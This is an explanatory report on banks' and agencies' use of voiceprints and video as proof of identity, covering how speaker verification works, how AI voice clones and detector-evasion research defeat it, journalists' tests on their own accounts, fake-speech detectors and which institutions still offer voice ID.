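# Voice and Video as Proof of Identity in Banks, Help Desks and Companies

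## How voice and video came to serve as proof of identity

Voice and video authentication means accepting someone's voice, or their face on a screen, as evidence of who they are. Banks and government agencies do it with software that compares a caller's voice with an earlier recording. Most companies do it without software. A finance clerk, for example, recognizes the managing director's voice on the phone and makes the payment. Both practices took hold when convincingly imitating a particular person required a gifted mimic or a recording of the right words. Since about 2023, ordinary software has been able to imitate a voice convincingly from a few minutes of recorded speech, and it now needs only seconds.

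### The three factors, and what it means for voice to be the only one

Security engineers sort proofs of identity into three kinds, called authentication factors. The *Glossary* of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists them as something you know, something you have and something you are. A password is something you know. NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements* gives examples of something you have, such as a device that generates one-time codes and a phone that receives them. A fingerprint, a face or a voice is something you are.

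A second factor is an additional proof of a different kind. Multi-factor authentication, as NIST defines it, requires "more than one distinct type" of factor, so a PIN, a mother's maiden name and any other facts the caller recites together count as one. An extra proof helps only if an impostor who has beaten the first still has work to do. One stolen customer file can yield both a password and a date of birth, but not the customer's phone. Voice and face are a weak pair for the same reason, since a single conference talk posted online supplies both.

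Banks mostly used voice checks to replace an existing proof of identity. HSBC told customers in 2016 that once they enrolled they would no longer need to recite their telephone password or PIN. Callers to the Australian Taxation Office keyed in their tax file number and then spoke. The software used the number to look up whose voice to expect, but employers and banks hold that number too, so it is closer to a username than to a password. At Barclays, according to its supplier Nuance (2013), voice was the "primary means" of authentication. Agents asked knowledge questions (questions about personal facts, such as a pet's name) if the software did not recognise the caller or if the request was above a set threshold. Barclays could therefore ask for two factors for a large request. For an ordinary one, an impostor could get in by passing either the voice check or the knowledge questions, whichever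 was easier.

Banks that "still trust" voice may rely on it to very different degrees. At one bank a matching voice may give a caller access to the account, while at another it may only spare the customer a few questions after the bank's app has confirmed the phone. A good imitation of the customer would do much more harm at the first bank than at the second. The risk at each organisation therefore depends on what else the caller must produce and what a match lets the caller do.

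### Software that compares, and people who recognise

NIST defines biometrics as "automated recognition" of individuals. In a formal check, the organisation first stores a reference, either a photograph or a voiceprint, which is a numerical description of a person's voice. On each later call, software scores the new sample against that reference and accepts the caller if the score clears a threshold. People choose the threshold and can test how often the system errs, and the organisation can switch the system off.

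Voice and video also serve as informal proof of identity when an employee recognises a colleague's voice or face on a call and acts on it. No policy document lists this practice as a security control, so nobody measures it or is in charge of retiring it, even after cases like Arup's. The engineering firm lost about $25 million in 2024 when fake colleagues on a video call persuaded an employee to send payments.

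For *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) cloned the voices of 220 people with a commercial service. They played pairs of short clips to 304 listeners and asked whether both clips came from the same person. The median listener answered "same" for 100% of the pairs of genuine clips from one speaker, 83% of the pairs of a genuine clip and a clone of that speaker, and 11% of the pairs from two different people with similar voices. A separate group of 300 heard single clips and judged whether each was real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 61% of the clones and 67% of the real voices, where guessing would give 50%.

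These listeners heard strangers, in clips that averaged about five seconds. A longtime colleague might do better, and the second group did judge longer clips more accurately. But the first group had no reason to hurry and no pressure from a boss, as an employee taking a call might. Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, did not find that people rate AI-generated voices as more human than real ones, an effect already reported for AI-generated faces. Clones can deceive people without this effect, since a clone only has to sound as human as the person it copies.

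### Error rates and attacks

No two recordings of a person are identical, so a biometric system can make two kinds of error. The false non-match rate is the share of genuine attempts that it wrongly rejects, for example when a customer calls from a noisy station. The false match rate is the share of impostor attempts that it wrongly accepts, for example when a stranger gives someone else's account number, speaks normally and scores high enough to pass. Raising the score needed to pass lowers the false match rate but raises the false non-match rate. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, 2025), the NIST rules for US government systems, requires a false match rate of one in 10,000 or better and recommends a false non-match rate under 5%. At those limits, one impostor attempt in 10,000 succeeds, and one genuine attempt in 20 fails, so the user has to try again or prove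 their identity some other way. Barclays was near the second limit in 2013, when, according to Nuance, the software verified 95% of enrolled customers on first use.

Testers measure the one-in-10,000 rate with "zero-effort" impostors, people who offer their own voice or face against somebody else's record. Temoshok and colleagues give this as a reason to limit the use of biometrics in general, writing that the rate "does not account for active impersonation attacks". A system could comfortably meet the requirement and still accept most good imitations.

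A voice clone is synthetic speech made to sound like a particular person. In January 2024, tens of thousands of Democratic voters in New Hampshire received a call in President Biden's voice telling them not to vote in the state's primary. According to Barrington and colleagues, the man who made the audio earned $150 for it and used a cloning service that cost as little as $5 a month. Deepfake is a wider term for synthetic or altered audio or video that shows a real person saying or doing something they did not, such as a video of a finance director ordering a transfer. Increasingly, a single program generates both sound and picture. *Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models* (2026) describes a small addition to a video generator that lets it produce speech in a chosen person's voice from a short recording.

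An impostor can get a fake into a biometric system in two ways. In a presentation attack, the impostor shows or plays the fake to the sensor, for example by holding a photograph up to the camera. In an injection attack, the impostor bypasses the sensor and feeds the fake straight into the data stream, so that a bank's app receives a forged video instead of the camera's picture. A liveness check tests whether the sample comes from a live person present at that moment, for example by asking the user to turn their head.

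### The launches, 2013 to 2018

Barclays began using voiceprints with its wealthiest clients. In May 2013 Nuance, an American speech-software company that estimated its own share of the commercial voiceprint market at 80%, announced that Barclays' wealth-management arm was using its product. While a client explained the reason for the call to an agent, the software compared 20 to 30 seconds of the client's speech with the voiceprint on file and silently alerted the agent when they matched. More than 84% of the clients had enrolled.

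The Australian Taxation Office followed in September 2014 with a system that recognises callers' voices from a fixed phrase. According to its *Voice authentication* (2021), callers enrol by saying "In Australia, my voice identifies me" three times and then answering questions from their tax records. On later calls, the voice replaces the questions. In Biometric Update's *More than 30,000 Australians registered voiceprints with ATO in biometric authentication rollout*, a senior official puts enrolments at over 30,000 in a fortnight. The Paypers reported that in April 2015 the office added a second product, which verifies people during ordinary conversation. iTnews' *ATO touts voice biometrics success* (2017) put the count at 2.9 million voiceprints.

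Big British banks began adopting voice logins in 2016. HSBC announced voice and fingerprint logins for up to 15 million customers in February, and Barclays opened its voice system to everyone with a personal account in August (Engadget, *Barclays swaps passwords for voice IDs for telephone banking*, 2016). HSBC's customers had to opt in, whereas Barclays enrolled its customers automatically and let them opt out. In the United States, USAA, which serves military families, had started voice and facial-recognition logins in 2015 (Zillman, *HSBC Wants Its Customers to Embrace ‘Biometric Banking’*, 2016). Lloyds Banking Group introduced voice logins in October 2018, including at Halifax and Bank of Scotland, after a pilot of more than 50,000 customers. Customers said "my voice is my password", and a successful match gave access to the account (Biometric Update, *Lloyds Banking Group deploys Nuance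 voice biometrics*).

### What the banks said in its favour

Speed was a common argument for voice verification. Barclays said it cut verification from 90 seconds to under 10, according to a Telegraph report relayed by Biometric Update. The Australian tax office's call-centre staff had been spending about 75,000 hours a year establishing callers' identities. Barclays also said that customers who had forgotten their passwords needed two minutes on average to get through the alternatives (Shepherd, *Barclays replaces passwords with voice authentication for telephone banking*). There is little reason to doubt these claims. Security questions were slow and irritating, and fraudsters could often find the answers.

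The security argument was that voices are distinctive. HSBC said "Like a fingerprint, our voice is unique", and Barclays' head of personal banking also compared voices to fingerprints. If voices are distinctive, strangers' voices will rarely match by accident, which keeps the false match rate low. But that does not stop someone from copying a voice on purpose. Temoshok and colleagues write that biometric characteristics "do not constitute secrets", and a voice is easy to obtain because people leave recordings of it in voicemail greetings and videos.

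Some people objected at the time. In IBTimes UK's *Barclays Bank Voice Recognition Security a 'Catastrophic Move' as Super-Rich Trial System*, Andy Kemshall of the security firm SecurEnvoy said that technology robust enough to protect bank accounts was decades away. Kemshall worked for a rival supplier, which is a reason to discount the word "catastrophic", but his concern has held up better than the comparison of voices to fingerprints.

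*You're the voice*, an explainer on the Australian system published by The Conversation in September 2014, acknowledged that someone with a recording of a customer saying the exact passphrase would have a strong chance of getting in. The suppliers' defences were software that tries to detect playback and the choice of passphrase. Few people say "In Australia, my voice identifies me" in ordinary life, so an impostor was unlikely to have a recording of it.

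### Cloning from minutes, then seconds

Voice cloning removed the protection that an unusual phrase gave, because a cloning program takes a sample of someone saying anything and produces the same voice saying whatever the user types.

Speech synthesis had long been able to imitate a particular speaker, but good results required clean studio recordings, and quality fell sharply for voices outside the training data. In January 2023, *Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) presented VALL-E, a Microsoft system that could imitate a voice absent from its training data using a three-second sample. VALL-E converts speech into a sequence of discrete codes. Starting from the codes for the sample, it predicts each next code, much as a language model predicts the next word. The researchers trained it on 60,000 hours of English speech,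 hundreds of times more than earlier systems.

Two months later a Guardian Australia reporter cloned their own voice from four minutes of speech and tried the clone on a working government system. It passed the voice check that the tax office and the welfare agency Centrelink relied on, as described in Biometric Update's *AI tools make layering technologies a requirement for voice authentication*. The reporter needed only the clone and a customer reference number to get into their own Centrelink account, according to the AI Incident Database.

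Since then the tools have become free and fast enough for live conversation. The models released with *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2026) clone a voice from three seconds of audio and begin speaking about a tenth of a second after receiving text. In November 2026, Clark, Mejjoute and colleagues published a cloning model that is free to download and runs in real time on a laptop or phone (*ZONOS3-Mini Technical Report*, 2026).

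In a comparison relevant to voiceprints, Clark and colleagues also used speaker-recognition software to score, from 0 to 100, how closely a clip resembles a reference recording of the same person. A second genuine recording of the speaker scored 73.8 and the clone scored 81.2, averaged over 55 sets of recordings in dozens of languages. The clone can score higher because a person's voice varies from one recording to the next, while the clone imitates the exact clip it was given. On recordings from everyday settings, however, the real speaker scored slightly higher, 79.3 to 77.3. The developers had also tuned the model partly against the same scoring software, which raised its score somewhat, although it had already reached 79.8 overall before that tuning. These scores don't give a pass rate at any bank, because banks' software and phone lines differ. But with the scoring software used here,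 a threshold low enough to accept the genuine speaker most of the time would also accept most of the clones.

OpenAI's *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024) described a model that copies a voice from a single 15-second sample. The company declined to release the model widely and urged "phasing out voice based authentication" for bank accounts and other sensitive information. Not everyone has followed the advice. A privacy notice from the Australian Taxation Office, dated 23 January 2026, still describes what happens when callers enrol a voiceprint.

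## How a voiceprint check works and how cloned voices defeat it

The enrolment the Australian notice describes is the first half of speaker verification, the automatic test of whether a caller's voice belongs to the person they claim to be. In the second half, the software compares the caller's voice on each later call with a stored voiceprint. Kassis and Hengartner explain in *Breaking Security-Critical Voice Authentication* (2023) that the software fetches only the voiceprint of the customer the caller claims to be, rather than searching the whole customer base for the nearest match.

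### From speech to a score

In current systems, a neural network produces the voiceprint by converting a stretch of speech into a vector, which is a fixed-length list of numbers, often a few hundred. One widely used network is ECAPA-TDNN. In *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis*, Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained an ECAPA-TDNN network on VoxCeleb, a public collection of more than a million speech clips.

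Such a network learns by sorting clips according to who is speaking. It improves by keeping features that stay the same across one person's speech, such as the resonances of the throat and mouth, the accent and the rhythm, and ignoring things that vary, such as the words or the microphone. After training, engineers remove the sorting step and keep the vectors. Two clips of the same person then produce vectors that point in nearly the same direction, even if that person was not in the training data.

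The usual measure of "nearly the same direction" is cosine similarity. For a stored voiceprint *a* and the vector *b* from a new call, it is

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}=\frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i b_i^2}}$$

The score lies between −1 and 1. Suppose each vector has two numbers instead of hundreds. If the stored voiceprint is (3, 4) and the call gives (4, 3), the top line is 3×4 + 4×3 = 24, each vector has length 5, and the score is 24/25, or 0.96. A caller whose vector is (4, −3) scores 12 − 12 = 0. According to Hong and colleagues, two genuine clips of one speaker typically score between 0.6 and 0.8.

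Some voices resemble many others, so some systems adjust the raw score before using it. *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2024), which reports on an international contest in detecting fake speech, used a method called s-norm. It rescales each score according to how the same two samples score against a panel of other speakers. The adjusted score measures how much more the caller resembles the customer than people in general do.

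### The acceptance threshold

The bank or its supplier sets the score that a caller must reach. Raising this threshold keeps out more strangers but also refuses more customers. Engineers often summarize a system by its equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where the two kinds of mistake are equally common. *Extracting Voice Styles from Frozen TTS Models via Gradient-Based Inverse Optimization* (2026) reports an equal error rate of 1.0% in its tests, at a threshold of 0.41. At that setting, the software would accept one stranger in 100 and refuse one genuine speaker in 100.

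A bank would normally want fewer strangers to pass than that. Hong and colleagues set their threshold so that one stranger in 10,000 would pass, which they describe as standard practice where compliance matters. The US government's guidelines set the same limit, although they no longer accept voice comparison.

A customer who is wrongly refused complains or takes up an agent's time the same day, but the bank may not learn that it accepted an impostor until weeks later, when the real customer notices the missing money. This gives the people running the phone line a reason to lower the threshold and little day-to-day reason to raise it.

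### Fixed phrases and ordinary conversation

Kassis and Hengartner distinguish three kinds of check by what the caller has to say. In a fixed-phrase system, the caller repeats the same words every time, such as "my voice is my password". A free-speech system works on whatever the caller says, as Barclays' did while clients explained why they were calling. A prompted system picks new words for each call, and a speech-to-text program checks that the caller said them.

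A fixed phrase makes the comparison easier. Because the words are the same each time, most of the remaining difference between recordings comes from the speaker, and a few seconds of speech are enough. But a fixed phrase also leaves the system open to anyone who has a recording of it, whereas an impostor is unlikely to have a recording that correctly answers a question the agent has just thought of.

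To attack a fixed-phrase check with a cloned voice, an impostor needs one short clip and can make it in advance, listen to it, remake it and play it as often as the bank allows. A free-speech check is still more work, because the impostor has to produce replies in the customer's voice while an agent waits. But cloning software that starts speaking a tenth of a second after receiving text has removed most of the awkward pause. Asking the caller to repeat prompted words adds very little protection against a clone.

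Conversation does have one lasting advantage because it gives the bank's software more speech to examine throughout the call.

### Why a good clone passes

Engineers set the threshold between strangers' scores and customers' scores, and a clone scores on the customer's side because it copies the customer's voice. Developers of cloning software try to reproduce the traits that the speaker network measures, and some, like Clark and colleagues, tune their models directly against speaker-recognition software. Lloyds used to tell customers that its check covered more than 100 characteristics of the voice. Measuring more characteristics helps tell two people apart, but it doesn't help much against a copy that reproduces all of them.

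*Extracting Voice Styles*, a July 2026 paper, describes a way of adjusting a speech synthesiser's stock voices to resemble particular real people without retraining the synthesiser. In laboratory tests, with the threshold set to let in 1% of strangers, a voice verifier accepted 51.7% of the imitations. It accepted only 1.4% of the unadjusted stock voices, about the same as for human strangers, which shows that the imitation got the voices through and that being synthetic made no difference. When the researchers relaxed the threshold to let in 5% of strangers, the verifier accepted 89.1% of the imitations. A bank that relaxes its threshold to spare genuine customers a second attempt may therefore make it much easier for clones to pass.

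In January 2026, Hong and colleagues used the stricter limit of accepting one stranger in 10,000. They took 20 minutes of genuine Mandarin speech from each of 50 people, trained three free cloning systems on it, and had each system generate another 20 minutes per person. The verifier accepted 82.7% of the clips from one system, 56.2% from another and 43.1% from the weakest, which is still more than 4,000 times the rate for strangers.

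The paper's abstract refers to commercial verification systems, but the researchers trained this verifier themselves and tested it without a fake-speech detector. The figures therefore measure how well voice comparison works on its own, not the pass rate at any particular bank. Many victims also have less than twenty minutes of speech available in public, though plenty of executives and politicians have far more.

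Raising the threshold would not fix the check, because the clones' average scores, 0.56 to 0.68, overlap with the 0.6 to 0.8 that genuine pairs typically score. A threshold of 0.7 would stop many of the clones, but it would also reject any customer whose real voice scored 0.65 that day.

### The journalists' tests

Reporters have tried the same thing on working systems, using their own accounts. In February 2023 Joseph Cox of Vice got into an account at Lloyds, as described in *How I Broke Into a Bank Account With an AI-Generated Voice*. Cox recorded about five minutes of speech and uploaded it to a free voice-cloning service from ElevenLabs. The bank's phone line asked for a date of birth, which Cox typed in, and then for the words "my voice is my password". The clone failed several times. Cox then generated a longer passage to make the rhythm sound more natural, and the next version gave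 access to the balance and a list of recent transactions and transfers.

Those failures show that Lloyds' software did not accept just any vaguely similar voice. A bank that locked the voice login after two or three refusals would have made the test much harder, and Kassis and Hengartner treat such a limit as a basic feature of any serious system. A run of refusals on one account is also a warning that a bank can spot without a fake-speech detector.

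Guardian Australia tested Centrelink in March 2023, using a clone made from four minutes of audio. Cyber Daily's *Free voice AI can be used for Centrelink fraud* reports that the cloning tool was free and that Nuance supplied the agency's software. Cox's date of birth and the Guardian reporter's customer number are both details that an impostor might find in leaked data or on an old letter, so neither would do much to stop someone who has already made a clone.

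The BBC's test added something closer to a real second factor. In *Cloned customer voice beats bank security checks*, Vahl describes calling Santander and then Halifax with a clone that an expert had made from a radio interview. Both banks let the clone in. Vahl made the first calls in the office with studio loudspeakers, then succeeded again at home with an ordinary iPad. Vahl mentions no failed attempts. *Voice Cloning Tech Is Breaking Customer Authentication Systems* (Devlin, 2024) reported the results on 29 November.

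Vahl was calling from the phone number on file, which Santander's system mentioned before asking for the phrase. As Vahl points out, a thief would also have needed her unlocked phone. This makes the result less alarming than the headline, since a stolen unlocked phone gives a criminal other ways into a bank account. But it also means the voice check added little or no protection beyond what the phone already gave.

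Tests by three reporters at four organisations are too few to establish a success rate. Each reporter also cloned their own voice and already knew the account details. The tests do show that the laboratory results carry over, at least sometimes, to commercial systems on real phone lines. The two British tests also allow a rough comparison over time. In 2023 Lloyds told Vice that it was aware of synthetic voices and was deploying countermeasures. About 21 months later Halifax, which belongs to the same banking group, accepted a clone played from a tablet.

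Lloyds, Halifax and Santander all defended the checks as more secure than knowledge questions. Santander said it had seen no fraud from voice ID. Lloyds had said much the same about synthetic voices in 2023, adding that voice checks had significantly reduced phone-banking fraud. These claims may well be true, because criminals tend to take the easier route, and guessing or buying the answer to a security question has long been easier than cloning a voice.

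"We have not seen any" is weaker evidence than it sounds, because when a clone passes, the bank's records show a successful login by the customer. The bank will find out only if money goes missing and somebody examines the recording. The harm may also come later, by another route. Vahl had recently spoken to a woman who believed a criminal's claim to be calling from her bank because he knew about her transactions, the same kind of information that the cloned voice unlocked.

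### Software that looks for synthetic speech

Comparing voices cannot rule out a copy, so suppliers add a program that estimates whether a machine produced the sound, regardless of whose voice it is. Engineers call this a spoofing countermeasure, or a detector. Some versions look for physical signs of a living speaker, such as mouth movements, but these need particular microphones held in particular places. Kassis and Hengartner found that the practical systems, including Nuance's, analyse only the audio.

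Most speech generators finish with a vocoder, a component that builds the sound wave from a more compact description and can leave small distortions or breaks that human throats don't make. Developers train a detector on thousands of labelled clips of real and synthetic speech so that it can score new ones. The caller then has to pass two thresholds, one for resembling the customer and one for sounding human.

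The main public benchmark is ASVspoof, a series of contests that began in 2015. For the fifth edition, Wang and colleagues used recordings from more than 4,000 speakers made on all kinds of equipment, while earlier editions used about 100 people in a soundproofed room. Volunteers built the fakes, tested them against a practice verifier and practice detectors, and improved them until the fakes did well. The fakes in the final test came from 16 attack methods that the contestants had not seen.

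Two detectors that had performed well on earlier editions did poorly, with equal error rates of 29% and 36%, where random guessing gives 50%. The best entrant using only the supplied training data reached 8.6%. Entrants who were allowed to use outside data and large pretrained speech models did much better, and the winner reached 2.6%.

The contest also showed that detectors vary widely in how much they add to a voiceprint check. A second track gave whole systems a combined penalty score, where lower is better and admitting an impostor counted as ten times as bad as refusing a customer. The organisers' verifier scored 0.69 alone and 0.68 with one of the older detectors added. The best entry, which combined speaker verification and fake detection, scored 0.08. A bank that says it has a detector could therefore have almost anything from no extra protection to a great deal.

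An equal error rate also slightly overstates how well a detector would perform in use, because testers set the threshold after the test, when they know the right answers, while a bank has to set it in advance. The organisers also fixed a threshold beforehand, and at that setting the winning detector would have accepted every fake in the test. Its scores ran from 0 to 1, but the organisers' threshold assumed a different scale. Rescaling the scores would easily fix this, but a supplier would have to remember to do it.

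### Detectors on unfamiliar generators

Detectors do worse on fakes from software that was not in their training data. Hong and colleagues trained a strong detector on clips from their three cloning systems, and its equal error rate on new clips from the same systems was 0.83%. On speech from eight newer generators, most of them closed commercial products or demonstrations, the rate rose to 24.84%. The second test had only 326 clips, so the exact figure is uncertain, but a thirtyfold rise is too large to be a sampling accident. Changing the language from Mandarin to English had a much smaller effect, and the rate stayed under 5%.

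In *Why Speech Deepfake Detectors Won't Generalize*, Berisha, Kadambi and Lenz (2025) offer an explanation for why fake-speech detectors generalize less well than speaker recognition. Speaker recognition relies on features of human speech that persist across recordings, so what a network learns from one group of people helps it recognize others. A fake-speech detector relies on the remaining differences between real and synthetic sound, which vary from one speech generator to another and shrink as generators improve.

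The variety of conditions makes the shortage of examples worse. If there were ten kinds of phone, ten ways of compressing a call, ten languages and ten generators, a detector's developer would need examples of 10,000 combinations, and each new generator would add another 1,000. Berisha and colleagues call the shortfall "coverage debt". An attacker only needs to find one combination that the developer missed.

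Researchers examined results for more than 160 sets of fake speech released between 2019 and 2024, pairing each set with nine collections of genuine recordings. Errors were fairly low for fakes from 2019 to 2022 and rose sharply for those from 2024. Genuine speech from meetings, interviews and social media clips was the hardest to tell from fakes, and people reading aloud were the easiest. This is a problem for banks because a customer on the phone sounds much more like someone in a meeting or interview than someone reading aloud.

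An attacker can also remove the traces that detectors use to identify a fake voice. Kassis and Hengartner wrote software that does this while leaving the customer's voice and the words intact. They tested it on 14 detectors and five speaker verifiers, including Amazon's commercial call-centre product, Connect. Against the weakest combinations of detector and verifier, the attack succeeded up to 99% of the time within six attempts. Amazon's system was harder to fool. According to the University of Waterloo's *How secure are voice authentication systems really?*, a single four-second attack on it succeeded 10% of the time, and the rate passed 40% in under 30 seconds. These detectors are now several generations old. The finding that they relied on a few removable cues may matter more than the percentages, because a newer detector could have the same weakness with different cues.

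### Detectors on the telephone

Phone lines alter every voice they carry. An ordinary call transmits 8,000 samples of sound a second, which cannot represent frequencies above 4,000 hertz, so the line discards any traces that voice-cloning software left above that limit. Compression then distorts the remaining sound in both real and fake speech. Internet calls add their own processing. *RTCFake* (2026), which presents 600 hours of speech sent through popular calling platforms, lists noise suppression, echo cancellation and lost data packets among the causes of distortion.

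The most realistic test of phone banking comes from Microsoft, which owns Nuance. Delgado, Ramondetti and colleagues (2025), in *On Deepfake Voice Detection*, had 80 people around the world play customers and fraudsters in calls to bank agents. The fraudsters chose their own cloning tools, ten in all, and either fed the clone directly into the call or played it through a loudspeaker. When set to wrongly flag 1% of genuine calls, the best overall model caught 88.2% of the clones fed in directly and 76.3% of those played aloud.

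The models did much worse on the staged calls when the researchers trained them only on clean clips like those in academic benchmarks. Adding fakes that had already been through a phone call to the training data helped more than using a model with 90 times as many internal settings. So a bank could learn more from a supplier's choice of training calls than from the model's size or fame.

Detection has improved a lot since then. In *Benchmarking Neural Defend ARCAS 290M*, Selvarajan, Verma and colleagues (2026) tested the current detector sold by their company, Neural Defend, on ten public test sets without adjusting it for any of them. Its equal error rate on ASVspoof 5 was 0.14%, compared with 2.6% for the contest winner two years earlier, and four rival commercial detectors have scored below 1%. Neural Defend's detector correctly classified 99.96% of clips that had been through the compression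 used on older mobile networks.

These results weaken the case that Berisha and colleagues made in 2025. A single detector now handles dozens of generators and most kinds of phone compression, though their explanation still fits the cases where it fails. On clips gathered from social media, made with unknown and mostly commercial generators, it caught 78.8% of the fakes. On a set that includes 11 recent cloning systems, it caught 99.84% of the original fakes but only 57.6% after they were played through a loudspeaker and rerecorded. The company found that the detector usually gives the social media fakes it misses a score close to that of genuine speech, so a stricter threshold would not catch many more.

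Selvarajan and colleagues advise buyers that call centres resemble the easier test sets, and that the replayed clips resemble audio re-recorded from a loudspeaker. That distinction is sensible when an impostor feeds sound straight into the line, but Vahl held a phone up to an iPad, which anybody can do. Both Microsoft's and Neural Defend's detectors did noticeably worse on audio replayed through a loudspeaker.

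### What an alarm is worth

Even a good detector can raise far more false alarms than real ones, because nearly all callers are genuine. Suppose a bank takes 1,000,000 calls, of which 100 are clones, and its detector catches 90% of clones and wrongly flags 1% of genuine calls. These figures are hypothetical, but the detector's accuracy is close to that of Microsoft's. It would flag 90 clones and 9,999 genuine calls, so fewer than one in 100 of its roughly 10,100 alarms would be real.

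In general, if a share *p* of calls are clones, and the detector catches a share *d* of them and wrongly flags a share *f* of genuine calls, the chance that a flagged call is a clone is

$$\frac{d\,p}{d\,p+f\,(1-p)}$$

Catching every clone would help little, because it would add only ten real alarms. Reducing false alarms helps much more, and so does a change in the mix of callers. The table shows three variations of the example.

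| Case | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 clones in 1,000,000 calls; detector catches 90%, wrongly flags 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Same calls, with the rates Selvarajan and colleagues found on ASVspoof 5 (99.94% and 0.16%) | 100 | 1,600 | 6% |
| First detector, but 10,000 of the calls are clones | 9,000 | 9,900 | 48% |
| First detector, used only on 20,000 risky requests that include all 100 clones | 90 | 199 | 31% |

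A bank can ask each caller the detector flags for another proof of identity. More than 99 in 100 of them are customers, so it can't hang up on them all or freeze their accounts. Having an agent listen carefully won't settle it either, because most people are poor at recognising clones. If the extra check takes 90 seconds, as long as Barclays once needed to verify a customer, 10,100 alarms would take about 250 hours of staff time per million calls, which a large bank can manage.

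The extra proof has to be a true second factor, such as a confirmation in the bank's app or a call to the number on file, because an impostor who has bought the customer's details could answer knowledge questions.

The last row of the table is a reason to concentrate checks on risky requests. A bank could let a flagged caller hear the branch opening hours and stop them only when they ask to add a new payee or change a phone number. Nearly a third of the alarms at that point would be real, enough to justify delaying a payment while somebody checks. But an impostor who only wants a list of recent transactions to use in a later scam would get it, unless the bank also treats reading out transactions as risky.

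Investigators can also use alarms after the call. They can look for several flagged calls from one number, or for a flagged call shortly before a customer reported fraud, and can send confirmed clones to the supplier as training material. Berisha and colleagues recommend roughly this role for detectors, as a source of warnings and risk scores, and advise against letting them decide alone whether a payment goes ahead.

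The lack of a flag from the detector is weaker evidence that a caller is genuine than the overall figures suggest. In the first example, the detector misses ten clones among nearly 990,000 unflagged calls, but an average over a million ordinary calls doesn't describe the risk from a criminal who has picked one wealthy customer, tried several generators and chosen to use a loudspeaker. If the bank can already confirm flagged requests through its app, it can confirm every large payment the same way, and a missed clone then costs it far less.

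## Which banks and public agencies still use voiceprints

A missed voice clone does a bank little harm if the caller must also provide something else, so it matters what each organisation asks for besides the voice. Banks rarely publish the whole procedure, but their customer pages give the outline. During 2026, Lloyds, HSBC, Chase, Wells Fargo, Schwab, Fidelity and Vanguard had pages online inviting customers to use a voice check. Most of these pages are undated, and some are clearly old. They are good evidence that a bank still offers the service, but weaker evidence of how its staff run it.

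### British and Irish banks

Enrolled Lloyds customers can reach their accounts by phone by entering their account details and saying "my voice is my password", according to Lloyds Bank's *Voice ID*. Bank of Scotland, in the same group, offers the same service (Bank of Scotland's *Voice ID*). Account details appear on bank cards and statements, so security depends almost entirely on the voice. If a customer holds products with several of the group's brands, the group may share the voiceprint among them, so one good voice clone might work at more than one bank.

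Lloyds still assures customers that nobody else can use their voice to access their account information, although Cox used a voice clone to get into a Lloyds account in 2023. The bank advises people who use a speech synthesiser not to enrol, because some of those machines share the same voice, but it does not warn about cloned voices.

HSBC uses *Voice ID* in the UK, the Channel Islands and the Isle of Man. The caller gives an account or card number and then repeats a phrase, instead of giving two digits picked at random from their security number. Someone guessing the two digits would be right about once in 100 tries, while a stranger's voice would pass once in 10,000 if HSBC's threshold is as strict as NIST's limit. Voice would then be a much better check against guessing, but probably a much worse one against a cloned voice, since the verifier that Hong and colleagues tested accepted between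 43% and 83% of clones.

Some of HSBC's wording predates voice-cloning tools. The bank still says that customers will be able to enrol in branches "once it's launched", and that fraudsters "can't replicate your voice". By November 2025, HSBC had dropped the launch language from its main UK site, but it had also changed its claim that its systems "will help detect" a recording to the stronger claim that they "will detect" it.

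In *DRN-5929733*, the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between British customers and financial firms, rejected a complaint about a voice check at first direct, HSBC's telephone and online bank. The customer, Mr N, failed the check on a line with poor reception and blamed the software's handling of regional accents. The agent asked him some questions instead, but he distrusted them and did not answer. The agent then offered to transfer him to somebody else, but Mr N hung up and later moved to another bank. The ombudsman found no evidence of a problem with accents. The decision gave Mr N until 10 February 2026 to respond. Part of the ombudsman's reasoning was that Voice ID "cannot be guessed or imitated like a password or PIN". It is fair to say that a voice cannot be guessed, but the claim that it cannot be imitated was about three years out of date.

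In the other case, Halifax told a customer in November 2025 that he was not eligible for voice recognition, without telling him why. The ombudsman found that Halifax was entitled to withhold its reasons (the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-6253088*, with a reply due by 13 May 2026) and described voice as one of several ways the bank checks callers, unsuitable for some customers. Two complaints are not a representative sample, but they show that both banks were using voice checks a year or so after the BBC's cloned voice got past Halifax's voice check, that staff fall back on questions when the voice check fails, and that a customer has no right to learn how much weight the bank gives to a match.

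To log in by voice, Santander customers must call from the phone number that the bank holds and then say "At Santander, my voice is my password" (Santander's *Telephone Banking*, as of August 2025). A Santander manager told FF News that the phone number identifies the caller and the voice verifies them, so that the bank doesn't "rely solely on the biometric". The phone number is a real second factor if the bank can be sure that the call comes from that phone, but a much weaker one if the bank only checks the displayed number. Callers without a registered phone can still get in with a Personal ID or card number plus a security number, so an impostor could try that route instead.

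Ulster Bank's business customers go through a striking mismatch between joining and using the service. To enrol, they give a customer number, a PIN, a password and a one-time passcode sent to their mobile. On later calls the software recognises them as they talk, with no need for the password, and the bank promises that "nobody can copy your voiceprint" (Ulster Bank's *Voice ID*). AIB in Ireland uses a set phrase that does the job of its old security questions, though it may still ask some, according to AIB's *What is Voice ID?*

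It is unclear whether Barclays, which introduced voiceprints to British banking, still uses them in 2026. *Santander launches voice recognition security checks* (Schraer, 2019) listed Barclays among six British banking brands already using voice recognition.

### American banks and brokers

Large American institutions more often say that risky requests will need further proof. Chase automatically builds a voiceprint while a customer talks to an agent, and had extended the service to "most customers" by June 2026. On later calls, a match means fewer security questions, though agents may still ask some, depending on the request. Customers who don't want a voiceprint can choose to answer questions every time (Chase's *Security as unique as your voice*). This is close to how Berisha and colleagues recommend using fake-speech detectors, as one input to a decision about risk, although Chase doesn't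 publish which requests trigger the questions.

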